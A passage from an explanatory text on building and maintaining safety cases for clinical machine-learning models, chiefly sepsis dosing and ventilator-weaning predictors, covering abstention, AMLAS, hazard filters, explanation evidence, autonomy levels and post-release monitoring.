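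### Withholding the advice

If the model abstains, clinicians can't accept wrong advice from it, but they also lose the right advice it would have given. The developer has to decide when abstaining is worthwhile.

The invented example gives a rule for this. Take a group of patients for whom the advice is right with probability $q$. Clinicians with explained advice make the correct decision with probability

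$$0.88q + 0.45(1-q) = 0.45 + 0.43q.$$

If clinicians alone would be right for 70% of these patients, they do better without the explained advice whenever $q$ is below 0.58. With plain advice, their accuracy is $0.60 + 0.20q$, so the threshold is 0.50. The explanation makes wrong advice harder to reject, so the model should abstain more often when its advice includes an explanation.

Abstention, like stated confidence, depends on the developer having a reliable estimate of $q$ for each group. A model that is wrong and overconfident will still give its advice. Counts of similar patients can catch some of these cases because they do not depend on the model's confidence, but a model can also be wrong about types of patients that are common in its training data, as the pneumonia models were about patients with asthma.

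## Writing the safety case and keeping it valid in use

A hospital can use dose limits, abstention and its own doctors to stop a model's wrong advice. Each of these misses some errors, so the safety case has to show that few enough errors get past all of them. Its writers start from a hazard, turn it into a requirement engineers can test, collect the evidence and record the remaining doubt.

### From a hazard to a claim that someone can test

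One hazard in sepsis care is that a patient with very low blood pressure goes untreated because the model suggested waiting. The hospital could require the model to suggest no treatment for fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients whose mean arterial pressure is below 55 mmHg. Suppose the developers run the model on 3,000 such patients from held-out records, and it never makes that suggestion. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, this would happen only about 5% of the time ($0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$), so the result is fairly good evidence that the model meets the requirement. Some doubt remains, because a pressure sensor may be faulty, the hospital's patients may differ from those in the records, and the requirement doesn't cover a patient with a pressure of 56 mmHg.

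Safety engineers often draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard kind of diagram. The main claim goes in a rectangle at the top, and lines lead down to the smaller claims that support it. A slanted box explains how the writers divided a claim, a circle refers to a piece of evidence, and a small diamond marks a claim that still needs support. Other shapes give assumptions and context, such as "adults in this intensive care unit". The diagram makes missing evidence easy to spot, but it doesn't distinguish weak evidence from strong evidence.

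*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS, a University of York method for building these arguments while a model is under development. Each of its six stages has a template for the team to fill in.

| Stage | What the team has to show | Example for a sepsis dosing model |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Where the model will work and which safety requirements apply to it | Adults with sepsis in one unit, with a doctor making the final decision |
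| Requirements | The model's own requirements capture those safety requirements | The limit of 1 in 1,000 above |
| Data | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Enough patients with heart failure, and correct times for every dose |
| Learning | The training choices suit the requirements | A log of why the developers chose 750 states |
| Verification | The model passes tests on data that its developers never saw | Extra tests on patients whose pressure is falling quickly |
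| Deployment | The model still meets the requirements in the real system | Tests with the hospital's own monitors and record system |

A failure at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one. Paterson and colleagues expect at least requirements for performance and robustness (the model still works when its inputs differ somewhat from the training data), but they don't include interpretability in that minimum. NHS Digital's 2023 *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* recommends considering interpretability case by case and adding it as a requirement where it matters. Neither document supports the strong reading of the 2026 claim.

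AMLAS was designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples, whereas a dosing policy learns from rewards. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to such policies. It recommends judging whole sequences of actions, because it is hard to tell whether a single action is safe. Its example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its goal in at least 60% of trips and spend no more than 20 time steps in danger zones. In 500 random trials, the vehicle reached the goal 60.8% of the time and averaged 15.5 steps in danger. In 250 trials that started close to an obstacle, it reached the goal 57.6% of the time and averaged 23.5 steps in danger, missing both targets. A dosing model could likewise pass on typical patients and fail on the sickest, so the verification team should report difficult cases separately.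 The vehicle trials also used a simulator that captured the vehicle's world perfectly, and no such simulator exists for sepsis.

### Explanations as evidence: the ventilator case

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) presents a partial safety case that relies on explanations. Its model predicts whether a patient in intensive care will be ready to come off the ventilator within the next hour. If doctors remove the breathing tube (extubation) too early, they may have to put it back urgently, and if they wait too long, the risk of complications such as pneumonia rises. The safety requirement is that "prediction of readiness for extubation is timely". It includes no number, so it is unclear what result would count as a failure.

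The safety case begins with the choice of model. On records from the MIMIC-III database, a convolutional neural network had an AUC of 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression and 0.808 for a decision tree. Given one patient who is ready and one who is not, the network ranks them wrongly about 8% of the time and logistic regression about 17%. This supports choosing the network over those two readable models, but the comparison may not be entirely fair. A random forest scored 0.748, and since a forest normally beats a single decision tree, the developers may not have tuned the other models well. They also did not try an additive model like the one Caruana and colleagues built for pneumonia.

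A second piece of evidence concerns the training data. Some patients had needed their breathing tube put back within 48 hours after it was removed, and the researchers suspected that including them would teach the model to recommend removal too early. They trained one network with these patients and one without, then picked a test patient on whom the two disagreed. The network trained without them correctly predicted that this patient still needed the ventilator. To explain the other network's error, the researchers used influence functions, which estimate how the error on one patient would change if a given training patient had slightly more weight. Three of the 15 training patients estimated to increase the error most had needed their tube put back, so the researchers excluded that whole group.

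This is a sensible way to find suspicious records, but it is weak support for the decision. The evidence comes from one test patient, chosen because the networks disagreed. Three out of 15 is also hard to interpret without knowing how common these patients were in the training data. If they made up a fifth of it, chance alone would produce about three. The excluded patients are also the ones for whom removing the tube went wrong, and a safety reviewer would particularly want the model to recognise them.

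Jia and colleagues used DeepLIFT to rank the network's 25 inputs by influence, to support the claim that the network relies on medically sensible factors. The top five were the patient's level of sedation, the oxygen concentration, the ventilator mode and two airway pressures. Age, gender and ethnicity had almost no influence. Clinicians found the ranking reasonable, and it matched a published checklist for taking patients off ventilators.

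But their approval shows only that the ranking is plausible, not that it is faithful to the network. DeepLIFT sometimes did worse than random highlighting in Fan and colleagues' tests. The choice of baseline adds to the doubt, because Jia and colleagues compared each patient with an artificial one who had the lowest recorded value for every input, a combination a real patient could hardly survive.

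The last kind of evidence is counterfactual patients, which are copies of a real patient altered so that the prediction changes. The real patient was a 78-year-old woman, and the network scored her 0.93 for staying on the ventilator, where a score above 0.5 means "continue". A program produced three altered copies with scores of 0.44, 0.17 and 0.36. Each differed from her in at least five inputs. Jia and colleagues took this as a sign of robustness, since no small error in one measurement had changed the advice, but they acknowledge that one patient is not enough to show it. The program also looks for varied examples and does not prove that a smaller change would have no effect. All three copies had a lower setting for one airway pressure, a different ventilator mode and a completed breathing trial, so an obvious next test is to change only those three inputs.

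The same inputs suggest a more serious problem. Doctors choose the ventilator mode, and they usually run a breathing trial when they already think the patient may be ready. The network may therefore be partly detecting that staff have started to take the patient off the ventilator. It would then score well on old records but give doctors little new information, like a model that relies on the hour of a blood test. A reviewer can raise this objection only because Jia and colleagues published the ranking and the counterfactuals, which is a reason to include such evidence even when it is weak.

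Their diagram marks the claims about data quality, technical validation and robustness as unfinished. They conclude that explanations are valuable in a safety case but cannot assure safety on their own, and that clinical trials will often be necessary.

### Limiting doses without reading the model

Festor and colleagues also applied AMLAS, but their evidence for the AI Clinician concerns the doses it recommends. They defined each of the four hazards with exact thresholds. Central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, is a rough guide to how much fluid is in circulation.

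| Hazard | Patient's condition | Dose | Clinicians' hazardous decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low pressure | Arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 |
| Too much vasopressor | Arterial pressure above 95 | More than 0.65 micrograms per kilogram per minute | 2,986 of 118,869 |
| Too little fluid | Arterial pressure at most 55, venous pressure at most 5 | No fluid | 356 of 661 |
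| Too much fluid | Arterial pressure at least 75, venous pressure at least 15, over 10 litres of fluid retained | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 3,517 of 9,409 |

Even before retraining, the AI Clinician would have made fewer hazardous decisions than the clinicians, 20,079 against 21,489. Festor and colleagues reduced its count to 18,929 by retraining it with 30 points taken off the reward for each hazardous decision, a penalty they found by trial and error. They estimated that the value of the policy fell from 99.5 to 90, but some fall was inevitable because the new scoring included the penalties.

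A penalty makes the model less likely to recommend hazardous doses but doesn't prevent it from doing so. A separate filter could check every recommendation against the four definitions and withhold any that match, which would reduce the count to zero. Imrie and colleagues suggest a similar override for their vehicle. The filter needs only the patient's measurements and the recommended dose, so this part of the safety case doesn't depend on the model being interpretable.

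The filter cannot stop a dangerous dose unless someone has defined it as a hazard. For example, the patient with pneumonia has a pressure of 58, which is above the threshold of 55, so a recommendation to give no treatment at 14:00 would not count as hazardous. The four defined hazards also miss dangerous changes over time, because each describes a single moment. In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) identified hazards by mapping how staff would use a similar model, and focused on sudden changes in vasopressor dose. A rise from 0.05 to 0.45 micrograms between 14:00 and 18:00 could be dangerous even if each dose was acceptable when it was given.

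Interpretability would help most with hazards that the safety case leaves out. Festor and colleagues list several that they did not include, such as giving fluid quickly to patients with heart failure. If one of the AI Clinician's states mixes patients with and without heart failure, no penalty can make the policy treat them differently, so developers have to redefine the state. They can find mixed states by listing the kinds of patients each state contains, which is a modest form of interpretation and much easier than understanding the whole policy.

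An explanation also exposed a weakness in the comparison between the model and clinicians. Festor and colleagues used SHAP to find out when clinicians made decisions that the study had labelled unsafe. Clinicians more often left low blood pressure untreated when the patient had a low lactate and little organ failure, so they may have chosen not to treat it in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Untreated low blood pressure accounts for nearly three-quarters of the clinicians' hazardous decisions. If many of these decisions were reasonable, the claim that the model is safer than clinicians is much weaker than the totals suggest.

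### Explanations in NHS safety documents

Developers who want to use explanations as evidence in England have to fit them into the hazard log and safety case that the NHS already requires. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) proposes five checkpoints for doing so. The last column of the table, which is not part of that proposal, adds a test for each checkpoint based on the problems with explanations described so far.

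| Checkpoint | Evidence that Gigiu proposes | Test that would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | A ranking of the inputs that matter most to the model | Change the top inputs and see whether the predictions change |
| Validation | Explanations of individual predictions | Include predictions that are known to be wrong |
| Clinical evaluation | Clinicians' reviews of the explanations | Compare clinicians' decisions with and without the explanations |
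| Release | A summary that links the explanations to each risk | Show that the control for each risk works |
| Monitoring | Changes in the explanations over time | Measure how much they change after harmless retraining |

Gigiu illustrates the checkpoints with a simulated sepsis warning system. In a SHAP ranking, age and white cell count had a lot of weight, while lactate and breathing rate had little. This was entered in the hazard log as a risk of missing patients with unusual symptoms. After the model was retrained on additional data, the ranking looked more balanced and was added to the safety case as validation evidence.

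The first step is useful, because an odd ranking is a good reason to investigate. The second is much weaker, because a developer could retrain a model until its ranking matches what doctors expect without helping it detect any more cases of sepsis. The safety case needs to show how many patients with unusual symptoms the model missed before and after retraining, and the example doesn't include those figures.

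Nobody has yet tried the checkpoints in a working NHS hospital. Gigiu describes explanations as "corroborative rather than conclusive", which seems right, but elsewhere calls them core safety evidence. The proposal sensibly advises developers to link every explanation to the exact version of the model that produced it, report how stable the explanation is, and start with lower-risk uses such as help with documentation, which would leave dosing models until later.

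### Hazards between the clinician and the model

A model can work correctly and still contribute to harm if a doctor misreads its output or sees it too late. Engineers can look for such hazards with System-Theoretic Process Analysis. They list the actions that pass between people and machines, then ask what would happen if each was missing, wrong, badly timed or applied for too long. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026) applies this method to AI diagnosis and identifies 12 unsafe actions and 22 ways they could arise. The unsafe actions include accepting a diagnosis without checking it and ignoring the AI.

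For the patient with pneumonia, the question about duration matters most. Advice that is reasonable at 14:00 may be dangerous at 15:30 if the patient's blood pressure has collapsed and the advice is still on the screen. Testing the model's recommendations at 14:00 would not reveal this hazard, so the safety case needs to require that advice disappear when important measurements change.

Hagiwara and colleagues also propose warning doctors when different explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. In their test on 40 images of moles and melanomas, two methods that highlight parts of an image had an average overlap of 0.13, where 1 is a perfect match, with a variance of 0.01. They count 0.4 or less as low agreement. Given that average and variance, more than four-fifths of the images must fall below 0.4, so a doctor would see the warning almost every time and probably learn to ignore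 it. Their example of worrying disagreement, an unusual mole that the model confidently called melanoma, had an overlap of 0.363, nearly three times the average.

To be useful, the warning would have to appear more often when the diagnosis is wrong, and the study does not establish that it does. Hagiwara and colleagues acknowledge that methods can agree about a biased model and disagree about a correct diagnosis. They have not yet tested the warning with clinicians. For now, the list of unsafe actions is more useful to a safety case than the agreement score.

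The hazards also depend on how much the system can do without a doctor. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose five levels of autonomy:

- The system gives information.
- It gives advice.
- It prepares an order that a person must confirm.
- It acts within fixed limits without approval for each case.
- It manages care and adapts over time.

A sepsis model could show a dose, fill in an order for it, or change a pump's setting. Even if the calculation is the same each time, evidence that doctors reject most bad advice does not show that the model can safely change the pump without their approval. Liu and Liu recommend an "autonomy safety case" that links each permission to evidence from where the system will be used. They add that a hospital need not aim for more autonomy, and that advice or confirmed orders may remain the right level. Their examples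 show how to classify systems but do not establish that delegated action is safe.

### A safety argument for the patient with pneumonia

The following argument covers the example screen described earlier, whose panel compares treatments up to 18:00. The system only gives advice. Doctors enter their own dose before the panel appears and place every order themselves. The main claim is that, among adults with sepsis in this unit, harmful doses are no more common with the panel than without it.

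| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The panel never shows a forbidden dose | Tests of a separate filter at and around every limit | A dangerous dose missing from the list, or a faulty pressure reading | Irrelevant |
| Forecasts are accurate under usual care | About 80% of later pressures fall inside the 80% range | Much worse results among the sickest patients | Irrelevant |
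| The panel compares similar patients fairly | Clinicians' review of what the model's states contain, and agreement with any relevant trials | A reason for treatment that the states leave out | Essential, unless a trial of this version supports the treatment claim directly |
| The records include enough patients for each estimate | At least 30 similar patients per option | Patients who differ in an important way, such as recent surgery | Helpful |
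| The drivers on the screen match the model | The forecast changes as shown when developers change each input | A driver that makes no difference | Essential |
| Doctors reject most wrong advice | A simulation that includes wrong doses that look ordinary | Doctors accept more wrong advice when they see the drivers | Helpful only if the simulation shows a benefit |
| Patients do no worse with the panel | A randomised trial | More deaths or hazardous doses, overall or in one group | Irrelevant to the overall result, helpful for finding a group at risk |

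If the hospital removes the drivers from the screen, the safety case no longer needs the claim about them, and interpretability is essential in only one place instead of two. The safety case still needs the claim about fair comparison, because the panel would be worthless without it. Until someone runs a trial, the best check is for clinicians to read the states and look for what is missing.

At 14:00 the pressure and lactate readings are current, and the 212 similar patients in the records are enough to estimate every option except giving neither treatment.

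The main remaining doubt is that the records do not include frailty. Estimated mortality on the example screen was 31% with a vasopressor alone and 38% with fluid alone. Suppose frail patients are 20 percentage points more likely to die whatever the treatment. Frailty would then explain the whole difference if it were 35 percentage points more common among patients who received only fluid, since $0.35 \times 0.20 = 0.07$. Doctors in the unit can judge whether that is realistic. They may know, for example, that they often avoid vasopressors in frail patients who do not want invasive treatment. Chance could also explain the difference, since the ranges around the two estimates overlap. The safety case should state both doubts.

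### Monitoring and withdrawal

The argument can become wrong after release even if nobody changes the model. Paterson and colleagues distinguish between monitoring a model's performance in use and periodically checking whether its safety requirements still make sense. The second kind of check mattered for a prostate cancer system they mention. In use, the system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard the original analysis had missed. NHS Digital recommends a specific requirement for data drift, meaning a change in the patients or measurements since training. It also wants manufacturers and hospitals to agree who monitors what, since the manufacturer is not always on site.

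Calibration is the easiest part to monitor. Suppose the unit checks one blood pressure forecast for each of 200 patients a month. About 160 of the later pressures should fall inside the 80% range, and chance alone would produce fewer than 149 in only about 2% of months. A lower count is a reason to investigate, but it may just mean the panel has improved care. For a fairer test, the hospital could hide the panel for a randomly chosen tenth of patients and check their forecasts, but it would take ten months to collect 200 patients.

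Overlap can shrink as more doctors follow the model's recommendations. If 90% of the next 212 similar patients receive the same treatment, only about 21 remain for the other three options combined, so none of those options can reach the minimum of 30. A model retrained only on those recent records would have no estimates for the alternatives. Developers can keep older records, if care has not changed too much, or ask doctors to randomise treatment when they have no preference.

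Gigiu recommends monitoring explanations for changes, but Arends and colleagues found that retraining alone can change them a lot. Developers should therefore retrain the model several times on the same data to measure the normal variation before treating a change as a warning. Repeating the explanations for a fixed set of patient records also helps. If the model has not changed, a deterministic explanation method should give the same result for each record, so any difference suggests a software fault. If those explanations stay the same while the average explanation across the ward shifts, the patients or their measurements have probably changed.

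The hospital should track how often the panel withholds advice. A sudden rise from 10% to 30% of patients might mean laboratory results are arriving late. A fall to zero is more worrying, because the checks may have stopped working. Staff can test the checks regularly by entering into a copy of the system an invented patient with an out-of-date lactate result.

Before release, the hospital should decide what each warning will lead to and who can switch the system off on every shift. Liu and Liu propose withholding, downgrading or suspending actions when the conditions behind them fail. For this panel, the rules might be:

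| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A forbidden dose appears | Switch off the treatment panel at once |
| Too few forecasts fall inside their range | Investigate, and hide forecasts for any group affected |
| An option has too few recent patients | Withhold that estimate |
| The drivers change more than retraining normally explains | Remove them until developers find the cause |
| Staff report a new kind of hazard | Suspend the part involved and repeat the hazard analysis |
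| Developers release a new version | Run it without showing its output to staff, and repeat the tests |

The past course should stay on the screen throughout, and staff need enough practice without the panel to manage when it goes.

Monitoring is slow to detect rare harm. If a unit treats 1,000 patients without a serious injury from the model's advice, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. At 300 patients a year, the unit would need ten years without an injury to bring that limit down to 1 in 1,000.
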